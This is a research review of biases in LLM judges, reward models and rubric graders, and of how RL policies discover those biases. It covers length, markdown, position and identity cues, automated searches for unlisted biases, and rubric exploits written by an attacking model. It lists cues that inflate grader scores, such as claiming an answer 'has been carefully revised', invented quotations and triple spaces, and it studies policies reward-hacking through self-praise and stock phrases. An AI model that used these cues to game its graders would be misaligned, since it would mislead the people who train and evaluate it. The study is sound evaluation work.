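Fifty pairs are weak support for Soumik's conclusion that Claude Sonnet 4 prefers concise answers. A judge with no preference that never calls a tie would score at least 0.12 from zero about half the time by chance, so Sonnet's −0.12 is compatible with no preference. Such a judge would score at least 0.24 from zero about 12% of the time, so even Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 isn't conclusive. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly prefer longer answers.

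The prompt also affects scores. When Soumik required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's score for longer answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. All five judges did detect missing content, preferring the complete answer to the truncated one in 88% to 100% of 25 pairs.

Some newer judges still favour length, and the studies' results differ partly because they test different things. In JudgeBiasBench, Zhou and colleagues test whether length can outweigh a difference in quality, while Soumik tests how much length matters when quality is about equal. A mild preference for length would show up in Soumik's pairs but rarely change a verdict in JudgeBiasBench. In both studies, the Claude models are among the judges least swayed by length. In a third test, adding a few explanatory phrases raised the scores of the small model Llama-3.1-8B by an average of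 only 0.16 points out of 10, according to Xu and colleagues. None of the judges in these studies is newer than 2025, so the results may not hold for the models that developers now use as graders.

### Formatting

A judge with little length bias may still strongly prefer markdown. Claude Sonnet 4 scored +0.68 for markdown in Soumik's test, and formatting was also the worst of the 12 biases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in JudgeBiasBench. Reward models are no better on the whole, and the seven in JudgeBiasBench lost between 20% and 50% of their correct verdicts to formatting.

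The preference for markdown varied by topic. On maths questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the markdown version every time, but on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards plain prose. Each of these results comes from 20 verdicts on ten questions. Lists and headers may well make a worked solution easier to follow, so some of the measured preference could be reasonable.

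On the 30 pairs that Soumik's two annotators also judged, four of the five judges chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for the annotators. Thirty pairs are too few to divide by topic, however. JudgeBiasBench gives firmer evidence of bias because its formatted answer is the worse one, and easier reading shouldn't normally outweigh a real difference in content.

### Position

Soumik calls position bias negligible, but bases this on pairs of identical answers, where a tie is the obvious verdict. JudgeBiasBench uses a harder test, in which the judge sees 500 pairs of different answers, first with the better answer first and then with it second.

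For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, 8% to 10% of correct verdicts became wrong after the swap. That may be mostly chance, because Ye and colleagues found in the tests described earlier that judges changed 7% to 14% of their verdicts on everyday preference data when they saw the same pair again.

Other judges have a position bias that chance can't explain. Qwen3-8B agreed with the human ranking on 86% of the pairs when the better answer came first. When the order was swapped, it lost 46% of those correct verdicts, so it was right on at most 60% of the pairs, even if all its earlier mistakes became correct. Kimi-K2-Instruct, a much larger model, lost 25% of its correct verdicts. Soumik also cites the benchmark *JudgeSense*, which reports that eight of nine judges ended up always choosing answer A on pairwise tasks. Position bias has faded in some of the stronger judges, but developers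 can't assume it is gone from the one they use.

### Origin, opinion and identity

Xu and colleagues tested seven biases, each with a favourable and an unfavourable cue. The table shows the average change in Llama-3.1-8B's scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Cue | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|
| Named author model ("GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:") | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | +0.16 | −0.60 |
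| Reviewers' opinion | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Citations | +0.02 | −0.79 |
| Tone | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Claims about revision | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Author's social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Unfavourable cues changed scores far more than favourable ones for all seven judges in the study. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points (GPT-4.1) and 0.94 points (Qwen3-14B). Favourable cues raised it by only 0.02 to 0.24 points, even though that average excludes two types of favourable cue that tended to lower scores instead.

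Reviewers' opinion is one of those two. The judge lowered the score whether the note reported a good opinion or a bad one, but it still followed popular opinion. If we assume that good and bad opinions have equal and opposite effects, the judge took off about 1.0 point for any such note, then added about 0.55 if the opinion was good or subtracted about 0.55 if it was bad.

The revision row is the important one for training. Training would not reinforce a cue that lowers the score, but a policy could easily learn to write that its answer "has been carefully revised". That sentence added 0.78 points on average, and 1.15 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

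In JudgeBiasBench, invented citations and precise-looking details affect some judges far more than others. Adding a citation turned 3% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts into wrong ones, compared with 63% of Prometheus's. Adding details such as exact figures did the same to 1.4% of Kimi-K2-Instruct's correct verdicts and 75% of Auto-J's. Zhou and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model for judging may teach it superficial correlations. But the four fine-tuned judges are also relatively small, so size could explain part of the difference.

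Cues about gender and race affected reward models more than generative judges. When the better answer opened with a sentence such as "I am a woman", reward models lost 15% to 35% of their correct verdicts. With the race version, they lost 18% to 55%. Generative judges lost 9% to 28% with the gender cue and 13% to 40% with the race cue. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge might penalize any out-of-place sentence at the start of an answer. A neutral opening, such as "I am a reader", would have shown how much of the effect depends on identity.

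We also can't infer much about a judge's bias from its accuracy on unedited pairs. Two of the reward models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the human rankings on almost the same share of pairs (83.1% and 83.0%), but the edits overturned 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's.

### What happens inside the judge

Xu and colleagues also looked for these biases inside three open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. As a language model reads a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called a hidden state. The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of the grading prompt, with the original answer and with the edited one, and subtracted one from the other. The differences for each bias lay mostly along three to five directions, which varied from bias to bias.

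They then changed the hidden state directly. If $h$ is the hidden state at one layer and $v$ is the direction they had found for a bias, they replaced $h$ with

$$h' = h + c\,v$$

and let the remaining layers run as usual. With a positive $c$ and an unedited answer, the judge scored the answer much as if it contained the unfavourable cue. With a negative $c$ and an edited answer, the score returned close to its original level. Random directions of the same length moved the scores by a tenth as much or less. The direction for a different bias had an effect in between, so the biases seem to share part of their mechanism.

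This is good evidence that the cue pushes the judge in a consistent direction and doesn't just make its scores unstable. The evidence applies best to the largest score shifts, because Xu and colleagues estimated the directions from answers whose scores had moved by more than a set threshold. They also don't claim that the judge always reaches a biased score this way.

A simple detector based on the hidden states could distinguish edited answers from originals with an AUC of about 0.97. (The AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a random pair of cases correctly, and 0.5 is guessing.) Predicting which edited answers would lose at least a point was harder, with an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks that the detector had not seen. A language model that read only the text had an AUC of 0.63. So the cue is detectable in the hidden states even in many cases where it doesn't change the score.

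### Position when there is only one answer

An experimenter can test a rubric grader that scores one answer at a time by changing the order of the criteria, the names of the score levels, or whether the grader marks all the criteria in one response or each in a separate call. The verdicts should stay the same because the answer hasn't changed. Swapping the order of answers isn't possible here, since the grader sees only one.

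*Order of criteria.* *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) grades texts with GPT-4o-mini using an original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a reworded version. Its method converts the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusts the scores afterwards. The method's agreement with the reference scores stayed fairly stable across the three versions, but its advantage over other methods was smaller when the rubric was short and simple. This suggests that order and wording matter most in long or ambiguous rubrics, where a developer is also least likely to notice their effect.

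*Score labels.* If a rubric describes five levels of quality and numbers them 1 to 5, an experimenter could keep the descriptions but call the levels A to E, or list the best level first. A sound grader would choose the same description each time. Changing the number of levels, however, also changes how fine a distinction the grader must make. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) found that graders agreed well with human labels when marking answers right or wrong, and less well with three or five levels. On the five-level scale, the model called many answers "partially correct" that people had labelled "irrelevant". This favours yes-or-no criteria, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the score labels.

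Marking ten criteria in one call takes much less compute than marking each in its own call, which matters when a grader has to score every answer in a training run. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compares the two methods, with at most ten criteria marked at a time, on medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark in which clinicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict with both methods on 89% of the criteria, but all the verdicts matched in only 36% of the conversations. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 73% and 8%.

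Chance explains little of this, because every model agreed with itself at least 98% of the time when it repeated an evaluation. The flips also seem to spread across many criteria. If each of ten verdicts had an independent 89% chance of matching, all ten would match about 30% of the time, which is close to the 36% observed. (The test set appears to contain only 50 HealthBench conversations, so the 36% is imprecise.)

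Larger models weren't always more consistent. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B's scores in the two modes agreed on 72% of criteria, and Qwen3-8B's agreed on 77%. Even with just three criteria, on the FLASK dataset, agreement for Qwen3-32B was only 70%.

These comparisons show that a verdict depends on the other criteria in the prompt, but not which verdict is right. Grading each criterion separately keeps the others from interfering, though a grader can still make the same mistake consistently.

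The effect on training also depends on the answers. In GRPO, interference that changes the same verdict on every answer to a prompt cancels out. It affects the advantages only when it changes the verdict on some answers and not others, which is likely when a criterion is a close call.

### When a damaged answer keeps its score

*RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, 2026) takes answers that a grader has already scored and damages them by negating sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. It then measures how the score falls as the damage grows. The tests use HealthBench and WildBench, which covers general questions.

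Negating sentences lowered the score sharply, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. If the slope runs from no negated sentences to all of them, negating a tenth of an answer lowers the score by roughly 0.04 on HealthBench and 0.06 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had a much weaker effect, and the score often fell by a quarter only after more than 35% of the sentences were changed. *RubricRobustness* counts this as a blind spot, since a useful grader should penalise an answer full of off-topic filler.

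Whether the grader is at fault depends on the rubric. Suppose a criterion is whether the answer advises the patient to see a doctor. Adding ten sentences about gardening doesn't change the correct verdict, so a grader that still marks the criterion as met is right. The score stays too high because no criterion covers relevance. If the rubric has a criterion against rambling and the grader marks the padded answer as meeting it, the grader is at fault. Comparing verdicts on each criterion would distinguish these cases, which comparing total scores doesn't. In both cases, a policy in training loses little reward by padding its answers.

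Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested single verdicts in a similar way. For each of 500 HealthBench conversations they chose one criterion, and a small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then judged both. In the 493 valid pairs, the outcomes were:

- It passed the satisfying answer and failed the violating one in 37.7%.
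- It did the reverse in 17.8%.
- It passed both in 21.7%.
- It failed both in 22.7%.

Random verdicts would produce each outcome about 25% of the time, so this judge did only somewhat better than chance. Mistral-7B probably caused some of the errors, since it may not have written what the instructions asked for. Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand but acknowledge that faulty answers and ambiguous criteria could have contributed.

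The strong response to negation in *RubricRobustness* is compatible with this poor result, because an average score can respond well even when many individual verdicts are wrong. Qwen2.5-7B passed 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones, and a difference of that size would show up clearly in an average over many criteria and answers.

### Reversing the criterion

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the answer and reversed the criterion. They took 1,000 HealthBench conversations with answers from two models, Gemma-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and had Mistral-7B rewrite each criterion to mean the opposite. If an answer meets a criterion, it should fail the reversed one. The judge was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

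| Outcome | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict reversed as expected | 16.8% | 32.2% |
| "Satisfied" both times | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| "Violated" both times | 82.4% | 64.7% |

In nearly all the failures, the judge marked the answer as violating both the criterion and its opposite. That can be correct, so these failures don't necessarily show that the judge ignored the criterion. For example, the opposite of "advises the patient to see a doctor this week" might be written as "advises the patient not to see a doctor this week". An answer that never mentions doctors meets neither, so the judge should mark both as violated. One of the two verdicts has to be "satisfied" only when the opposite is a plain negation, such as "does not advise the patient to see a doctor this week".

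Bagaria and colleagues checked by hand that the rewritten criteria reversed the meaning, but an answer can still meet neither version. This could also explain why Gemma's answers had the lower figure, if they left more of the relevant points unmentioned. The judge may also have tended to answer no. The test can't separate these explanations, so 83% and 68% are upper limits on the judge's error rate here rather than estimates of it. Marking both versions "satisfied" would be much harder to defend, and the judge hardly ever did that.

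Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone, without the answer. Its balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. This can happen even with a fair judge, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. If small models almost never give the correct dose of a drug, anyone can predict that their answers will fail a criterion about the dose. They recognise this, which is why they ran the two reversal tests.

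The results come from one 7-billion-parameter judge, and stronger graders may do much better. The method is still worth copying, with plain negations and a human verdict on every pair, because it detects flawed graders that would pass the usual bias tests.

### Does splitting the grade reduce bias?

Splitting a grade into criteria should reduce noise. If a grader makes independent random errors on ten equally weighted criteria, many of them cancel in the average. A bias that favors the response on every criterion doesn't cancel. If self-praise raises the chance of undeserved credit by 10 percentage points on each criterion, the average reward rises by 0.10 whether the rubric has one criterion or ten. Splitting reduces bias only if the narrower questions are less sensitive to irrelevant features such as self-praise. This seems plausible for "names the correct starting dose" and less so for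 "explains the risks clearly".

There is some evidence that using separate criteria helps. *RubricReviewer* (2026), a system for reviewing scientific papers, shifted its ratings less than the systems it was compared with when a paper contained a hidden instruction to recommend acceptance. Its developers credit the separate criteria, but the systems may differ in other ways too. *RubricReviewer* also ties each verdict to content from the paper, which could help by itself. The better agreement on yes-or-no marks also supports using small, definite questions.

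Adding a rubric to an ordinary judge has produced less encouraging results. Soumik asked the five judges to score accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing a winner. Changes in agreement with human labels on 400 pairs ranged from −1.0 to +2.2 percentage points, and none was significant. On 200 pairs where the worse answer is superficially appealing, Llama 3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 66.5% to 58.5%. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave rubrics to six judges on 1,056 pairs, and changes in accuracy ranged from −0.25 to +3.28 points.

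Li and colleagues describe two ways a rubric can do harm. A judge may overlook a fault that isn't in the rubric but that it would have noticed without one. It may also give similar scores on all the criteria because a good impression on one carries over to the rest. This halo effect defeats the purpose of scoring the criteria separately, since one attractive feature can raise every score.

In both studies, though, the judge saw the whole rubric at once. In Soumik's set-up, it could choose a winner that its own criterion scores didn't support. A grader that marks each criterion in a separate call and adds up the results with a formula should be less prone to a halo effect, because no call sees the other verdicts. But each call still sees the whole answer, including any claim that the answer meets every requirement.

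Separate yes-or-no criteria are therefore a sensible default, mainly because they reduce noise and make wrong verdicts easier to find. The evidence that they reduce bias is weaker. A direct test would give one judge the same paired edits twice, once for an overall grade and once with each criterion in its own call. None of these studies reports that comparison.

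## Searching for biases that nobody has listed

A paired edit can only test a feature that someone has already thought of. The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B showed little net bias on JudgeBiasBench, and *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that it led the RewardBench 2 ranking of reward models in early 2026. Yet an automated search found that it often gives a higher score to text with three spaces between the words, a feature that nobody would think to list.

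In a search for unlisted biases, a language model proposes features, and a rewriting model adds each one to a batch of answers. The search keeps the features that raise the score when they shouldn't, then tries variations on them.

### A search on a reward model

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) presents a search that needs only the reward model's inputs and outputs. It computes two numbers for each candidate feature $A$, using the same pairs of answers edited to differ in that feature. $R(A)$ is the mean signed change in the reward model's score when an answer gains the feature. $J(A)$ is the share of pairs in which a reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature, counting a tie as half. The feature counts as a bias if $R(A) > 0$ and $J(A) < 0.5$, meaning that adding it raises the reward model's score on average, but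 the judge more often prefers the version without it.

The search handles one topic at a time, such as Python debugging or conspiracy theories, because a reward model may like a feature in one kind of answer only. For each of 20 topics, it works as follows:

1. Six open models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model reads several scored answers to the same prompt and suggests features that go with the scores. The researchers reverse the scores first, so the answers that the reward model liked best appear to be the worst. This steers the suggestions towards things that sound like faults. The instructions don't mention reward models, which might prompt a recital of biases from the literature.
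3. After merging near-duplicates, the search has 64 candidates. GPT-5 mini adds each feature to a small batch of answers with as few other changes as possible, and the search calculates $R$ and $J$.
4. The search keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high $R$ and low $J$. A language model writes four variations on each, and the testing starts again, for five rounds in total.

The researchers then test the last ten candidates on new prompts with two more rewriting models from other companies, which makes it less likely that the result comes from the way one model rewrites text. They also read the candidates that remain and remove any that people wouldn't mind. Seventeen candidates, from 7 of the 20 topics, reached a final test on unseen prompts. For 10 of them, the reward model's preference for the candidate and the judge's preference against it were both statistically significant.

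### Triple spaces and invented quotations

The search found the triple spaces on questions about politics. It got there because one of the sampled answers happened to contain a typo, which led the language model to propose typos as a feature.

| Round | Candidate | $R$ | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Wider gaps between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
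| 3 | Three spaces instead of one | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two candidates had a negative $R$, so a search that dropped all such candidates would never have reached the third. This search drops at most 40% of the candidates for a low $R$ in each round, so some low-scoring candidates can survive and lead to better ones. The preference for triple spaces also appeared on most other topics that call for plain conversational text.

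On questions about events that never happened, the search proposed adding an unsourced quotation from a named official. In one pair, the original answer says that it can't verify a rumour about a video game, and the edited answer attributes that statement to the game's studio. The researchers suspected a broader bias towards made-up detail, which the search had not identified, so they wrote that feature by hand and tested it. Invented details raised the score by 2.52 points on average, although the judge preferred them in only 15.6% of pairs. Skywork's scores follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a gap of 2.52 means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer with probability $1/(1+e^{-2.52})$, or about 93%.

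Some of the other pairs are less convincing because the original answer is a bare refusal. In one, the rewriter expands "I can't fulfill that request" from 5 words to 29 by adding a sentence about mistakes that get gatecrashers caught. The reward model may give a higher score after almost any addition to such a curt answer. Adding a neutral sentence of the same length would have shown how much the feature itself contributes.

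### Planting biases to test the search

When a search finds no biases on 13 of 20 topics, there may be none to find, or the search may have missed them. One way to tell is to check whether the search finds biases known to exist.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy first tested seven familiar formatting features. On 512 varied prompts, only bold type raised the reward model's scores, while on 64 requests for how-to guides, lists did too. These results roughly agree with earlier work on another reward model. The experiment tests the paired edits but not the search, because the researchers supplied the features themselves.

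They then injected biases toward three features that a simple program can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. They used the same reward model as both the biased model and the reference judge. For the biased model, they added a fixed bonus to the score of every answer with the feature, and for the reference judge, they subtracted the same amount. They also added random noise to both scores.

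The language model often proposed the right feature even when the noise swamped the bonus. This suggests that it partly proposes whatever varies visibly between answers and doesn't rely much on their scores. That does little harm, because the paired edits sort the candidates afterwards. How common the feature was mattered more. The model did best when a fair share of the sampled answers had the feature and a fair share lacked it. Each setting had only ten trials, so the recovery rates are rough, and the test covers only the first round of proposals. A harder test would plant a rare bias and check whether the later rounds of variation could find it.

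The case for those later rounds rests on a comparison of three searches, each with 320 candidates. One ran five rounds with four variations per survivor, another ran three rounds with eight, and the flat search proposed all 320 before testing any. The researchers ranked each search's validated biases from strongest to weakest and added up their strengths, discounting any bias whose description resembled that of a stronger one:

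$$\sum_i R(A_i)\,\bigl(1 - \text{highest similarity to a stronger bias}\bigr)$$

If two biases have strengths of 2 and 1 and a similarity of 0.9, the total is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1, so finding the same bias twice adds little to the total. The five-round search ranked first, the three-round search second and the flat search last. But each search ran only once, and only six topics produced any validated biases, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive.

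### Learning from a judge's mistakes

*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searches for biases in LLM judges that compare two answers. The method starts with a library of seven known biases and looks for new ones in the judge's explanations of its wrong verdicts. A larger "teacher" model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, picks a bias from the library at random and rewrites the worse answer in a pair to appeal to that bias. If the judge then picks the worse answer, the method asks it to explain its mistaken reasoning in more depth. The teacher reads the explanation, names the bias behind it and merges that bias with any similar ones.

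Each new candidate bias is then tested on JudgeBench, a set of 620 pairs of answers, one of which is objectively correct. The teacher rewrites every wrong answer to appeal to the candidate bias. If the judge's error rate rises, the bias is added to the library and helps provoke new mistakes in the next round. The search runs for up to four rounds.

The method validated between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven judges with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The biases included preferences for new or unusual information and for answers that match a source's wording exactly. The rewrites raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. Llama-3.1-8B's error rate rose from 41.7% to 52.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

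The number of biases is less informative than it looks, because even a tiny rise in the error rate counts as a bias. Suppose a rewrite has no real effect but flips 60 of the 620 verdicts at random. The error rate will rise almost half the time, and when it does, the average rise will be about 1 point. Chance can't explain an average rise of 6.9 points, so the judges have real weaknesses, but many of the listed biases may not be real. The count also depends on the teacher. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 29 with the original teacher, 19 with GPT-OSS-120B and 9 with GPT-OSS-20B.

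It is unclear how much of the effect comes from length. In a separate test on two judges, the rewritten answers were about 31% longer than the originals, and error rates rose by about 21 points. When Lai and colleagues cut the rewrites to roughly the length of the originals, the rise shrank to 2.2 points. They conclude that length isn't the whole explanation, which seems right, but it could be most of it. Cutting off the end of an answer also makes it worse, so the other biases probably have an effect larger than 2.2 points.

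### Attacking a whole rubric

A rubric's wording can also make it easy to exploit. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) audits sets of reusable criteria, which apply to many prompts. For each criterion, an attacking model writes 500 answers meant to score highly while violating the criterion's intent. A judge scores them from 0 to 10. A third model, the verifier, decides without seeing the score whether each high-scoring answer is genuine or an exploit. The verified fool rate is the share of attacks that score at least 7 and that the verifier calls exploits.

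The audit also measures how well three judges agree when they use the same rubric, with a coefficient that is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. Agreement was a poor guide to the fool rate. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, rubrics from two methods had nearly the same agreement (0.805 and 0.811) but fool rates of 68.7% and 29.5%. Of the six rubric sources, the one with the lowest average agreement across four datasets (0.32) also had the lowest average fool rate (30%).

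Judges can agree on a reading of a criterion that misses its point. If a criterion asks an answer to base its claims on evidence, all three judges may reward anything that looks like a citation. Roy and colleagues argue that precise criteria even help an attacker, because they specify what an answer has to imitate. The rubrics with the lowest fool rate may have done well partly because few of their criteria applied. On one of the datasets, only 3% applied to a typical prompt, which gave the attacker little to imitate.

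Adding clauses to a rubric is another defence besides vagueness. Roy and colleagues edited their own rubrics, for example to ban rewarding lists that add no meaning or to cap the score of any answer with a false claim. The fool rate fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement hardly changed (0.531 to 0.519).

### Whose verdict is the reference?

The search on Skywork finds disagreements between two models. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that the same method would work for any two models, even if neither is better. A supposed bias may therefore be a case where the reference judge is wrong and the reward model is right. One of the 17 candidates, on conspiracy theories, was a suggestion to speak to a mental health professional if the topic is causing distress. Some people would find that patronising and others kind, so it is not clearly a fault in the way that an invented quotation is.

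The opposite error, missing a real bias, is harder to notice. If the reward model and the reference judge share a bias, $J(A)$ is above 0.5 and the search discards the feature. Claude Sonnet 4 strongly preferred markdown in Soumik's test, and if its successor does too, this search can't identify a preference for markdown as a bias. Using several judges from different companies would help only where their biases differ.

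BiasScope largely avoids the problem by using questions with objectively correct answers, but this limits the validation to such questions. The labels can also become wrong, because the teacher may correct a wrong answer while rewriting it to be more appealing. Another language model judged that the two answers in a pair agreed in 6.6% of the original pairs and 8.5% of the rewritten ones. This increase is small compared with the average rise in errors, but large enough to account for some of the weaker biases.

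Annotators found more such cases in JudgeBench-Pro, a harder benchmark that Lai and colleagues built from rewrites that had fooled Qwen3-32B in both answer orders. The annotators removed 163 of the 1,341 pairs (12%) because the two answers had the same outcome. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of the remaining 1,178, even though the biases came from a search on a judge with 1.5 billion parameters. This is good evidence that some biases carry over to much stronger models, although selecting pairs that had already fooled one judge inflates the error rate.

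PReMISE uses the verifier as its reference. Roy and colleagues compared the verifier with a panel of three people on 42 high-scoring answers. The verifier flagged 22 answers as exploits, but the panel disagreed on 6 of them. The verifier also missed 3 of the 19 exploits that the panel found. The fool rates are therefore approximate, and the large gaps between rubrics are more informative than the exact percentages.

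### What a policy would have to stumble on

A bias that an auditor finds may still have no effect on training if the policy never writes the feature that triggers it, as Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy acknowledge. Triple spaces appeared in 0.0% of their sampled answers about politics, so a policy that writes like those models would have almost no chance to learn that triple spaces raise its reward. But 14.8% of the answers about made-up events already claimed to have run a search and reported findings. At that rate, if we treat the answers as independent, about 92% of GRPO groups of 16 would contain at least one such answer.

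The attacker in PReMISE has an even greater advantage, because it reads the criterion and is told to exploit it. Roy and colleagues didn't train a policy on their rubrics, so their fool rates don't measure how often a trained policy would find the same exploits. Counting how often the policy's outputs already contain each suspect feature is an easy way to decide which biases to investigate first, though the counts can change during training.

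## How soon a model in training finds the bias

The policies in CHERRL took from 68 to 478 training steps to find a bias, although exploiting any of the biases added the same 0.5 to an answer's clean score, which runs from 0 to 1. Wang, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a dataset of instruction-following tasks. In each run, one judge gave the clean score, and a second, biased judge added the bonus when it detected the shortcut. The runs covered four types of bias. The lexical bias rewards a particular word or phrase, such as "empower" on VerInstruct or a closing "feel free to ask" on HealthBench. The other three reward a polite or reassuring closing (tone), a three-part structure (format) and self-praise.

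### Shortcuts that occur in good answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues propose that a policy finds a shortcut sooner when good answers already tend to contain it. For example, if good medical answers often end by inviting more questions, GRPO reinforces the invitation along with the good advice, and the policy soon receives the bonus regularly. Self-praise would not be reinforced this way if it appeared mainly in weak answers.

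To measure this, they use an odds ratio. Let $B$ mean that an answer contains the shortcut and $T$ that it succeeds at the task, which they define as a clean score above 0.5. Then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P(B \mid T)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(B \mid T)\bigr)}{P(B \mid \neg T)\,/\,\bigl(1-P(B \mid \neg T)\bigr)}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the shortcut is more common in successful answers, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more common in unsuccessful ones. They calculate it from the first 60 training steps, before the onset in any of the runs. Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

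| | Successful | Unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|
| With self-praise | 20 | 50 |
| Without self-praise | 380 | 550 |

The odds of self-praise are 20/380 (0.053) among the successful answers and 50/550 (0.091) among the others, so the odds ratio is 0.58. The six runs in which the policy found the bias had these ratios and onsets:

| Dataset | Shortcut | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
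| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 |
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 |

Lower ratios tend to go with later onsets. The rank correlation is about −0.83, where −1 would mean that a higher ratio always came with an earlier onset. This is only suggestive, because six values in random order would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 6% of the time. The correlation also depends heavily on the two self-praise runs and weakens to −0.4 without them, so anything else that sets self-praise apart could produce the same pattern.

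Only two of the six shortcuts were more common in good answers than in poor ones. The "feel free" closing was slightly less common in good answers (a ratio of 0.91), yet the policy found it by step 91, so a positive link with success doesn't explain why it was easy to find.

The ratio also pools the answers to all prompts, whereas GRPO compares only answers to the same prompt. Suppose half the prompts are easy, with 80% of answers succeeding, and half are hard, with 20% succeeding. A polite closing appears in 10% of answers to the easy prompts and 2% of answers to the hard ones, regardless of how good the answer is. The pooled odds ratio is then about 2.5, but on any single prompt the closing is unrelated to success, so the clean reward doesn't make it more common. A ratio calculated within each prompt's group would fit the explanation better.

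### The effect of a larger bonus

Wang, Hao and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a smaller and a larger bonus. The ratios in this table again come from the first 60 steps.

| Bonus (α) | HealthBench lexical: ratio | Onset | VerInstruct format: ratio | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 133 | 0.88 | 316 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 91 | 0.86 | 301 |
| 1.0 | 0.87 | 70 | 0.95 | 262 |

Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 nearly halved the onset in the lexical run but brought it forward by only 17% in the format run. GRPO itself limits what a larger bonus can do. Suppose that eight answers to a prompt have clean scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that one answer of average quality contains the shortcut. Its advantage is

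$$\frac{0.875\,\alpha}{\sqrt{0.04+\alpha^2/8}}$$

which is about 1.2 for a bonus of 0.3, 1.6 for 0.5 and 2.2 for 1.0. However large the bonus, the advantage can't exceed 2.5, because the bonus also widens the spread that GRPO divides by.

The earlier onset in the format run may come partly from the definition of onset, which requires an average gap of 0.08 to 0.12 between the proxy and clean rewards. The gap reaches 0.10 when 10% of answers earn a bonus of 1.0, or when 33% earn a bonus of 0.3. Wang, Hao and colleagues describe these thresholds for a bonus of 0.5. If they used the same thresholds for the other runs, a larger bonus would give an earlier onset even if the policy behaved the same way.

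A separate count of how often the shortcut appeared supports this suspicion. The share of answers with the favoured format reached 20% at step 171 with each of the two smaller bonuses and at step 169 with the largest. The share with the "feel free" closing reached 20% at steps 139, 93 and 80 as the bonus increased, so a larger bonus did speed up discovery of that shortcut.

Wang, Hao and colleagues conclude that a lower ratio goes with a later onset at every bonus size. Their figures support this only for a bonus of 0.5. At 0.3 and 1.0, the format run has both the higher ratio and the later onset. If the ratios come from the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the format run has the higher ratio at all three bonus sizes.

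Ratios from different datasets may not be comparable, and within each dataset the order is perfect in the original six runs. But the repeated runs cover only one bias per dataset, so they don't test whether that order holds when the bonus changes.

The repeated runs also give an idea of how precise the ratios are. They all start from the same model, yet the ratio for the lexical shortcut varies between 0.79 and 0.91. In the format run with a bonus of 0.5, the ratio is 1.01 over the first 30 steps and 0.86 over the first 60. These differences are as large as most of the gaps between the four higher ratios in the original table.

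### How often the shortcut appears at the start

A simpler explanation is that the policy finds common shortcuts before rare ones. If a share $p$ of answers contains the shortcut, the chance that a group of $n$ answers includes at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With eight answers per prompt, a feature present in 0.1% of answers appears in about 0.8% of groups, and one present in 1% appears in about 7.7%. With 32 prompts per step, the rarer feature appears in about one group every four steps, and the more common one in two or three groups per step. The policy therefore gets roughly ten times as many chances to learn that the more common feature raises the reward.

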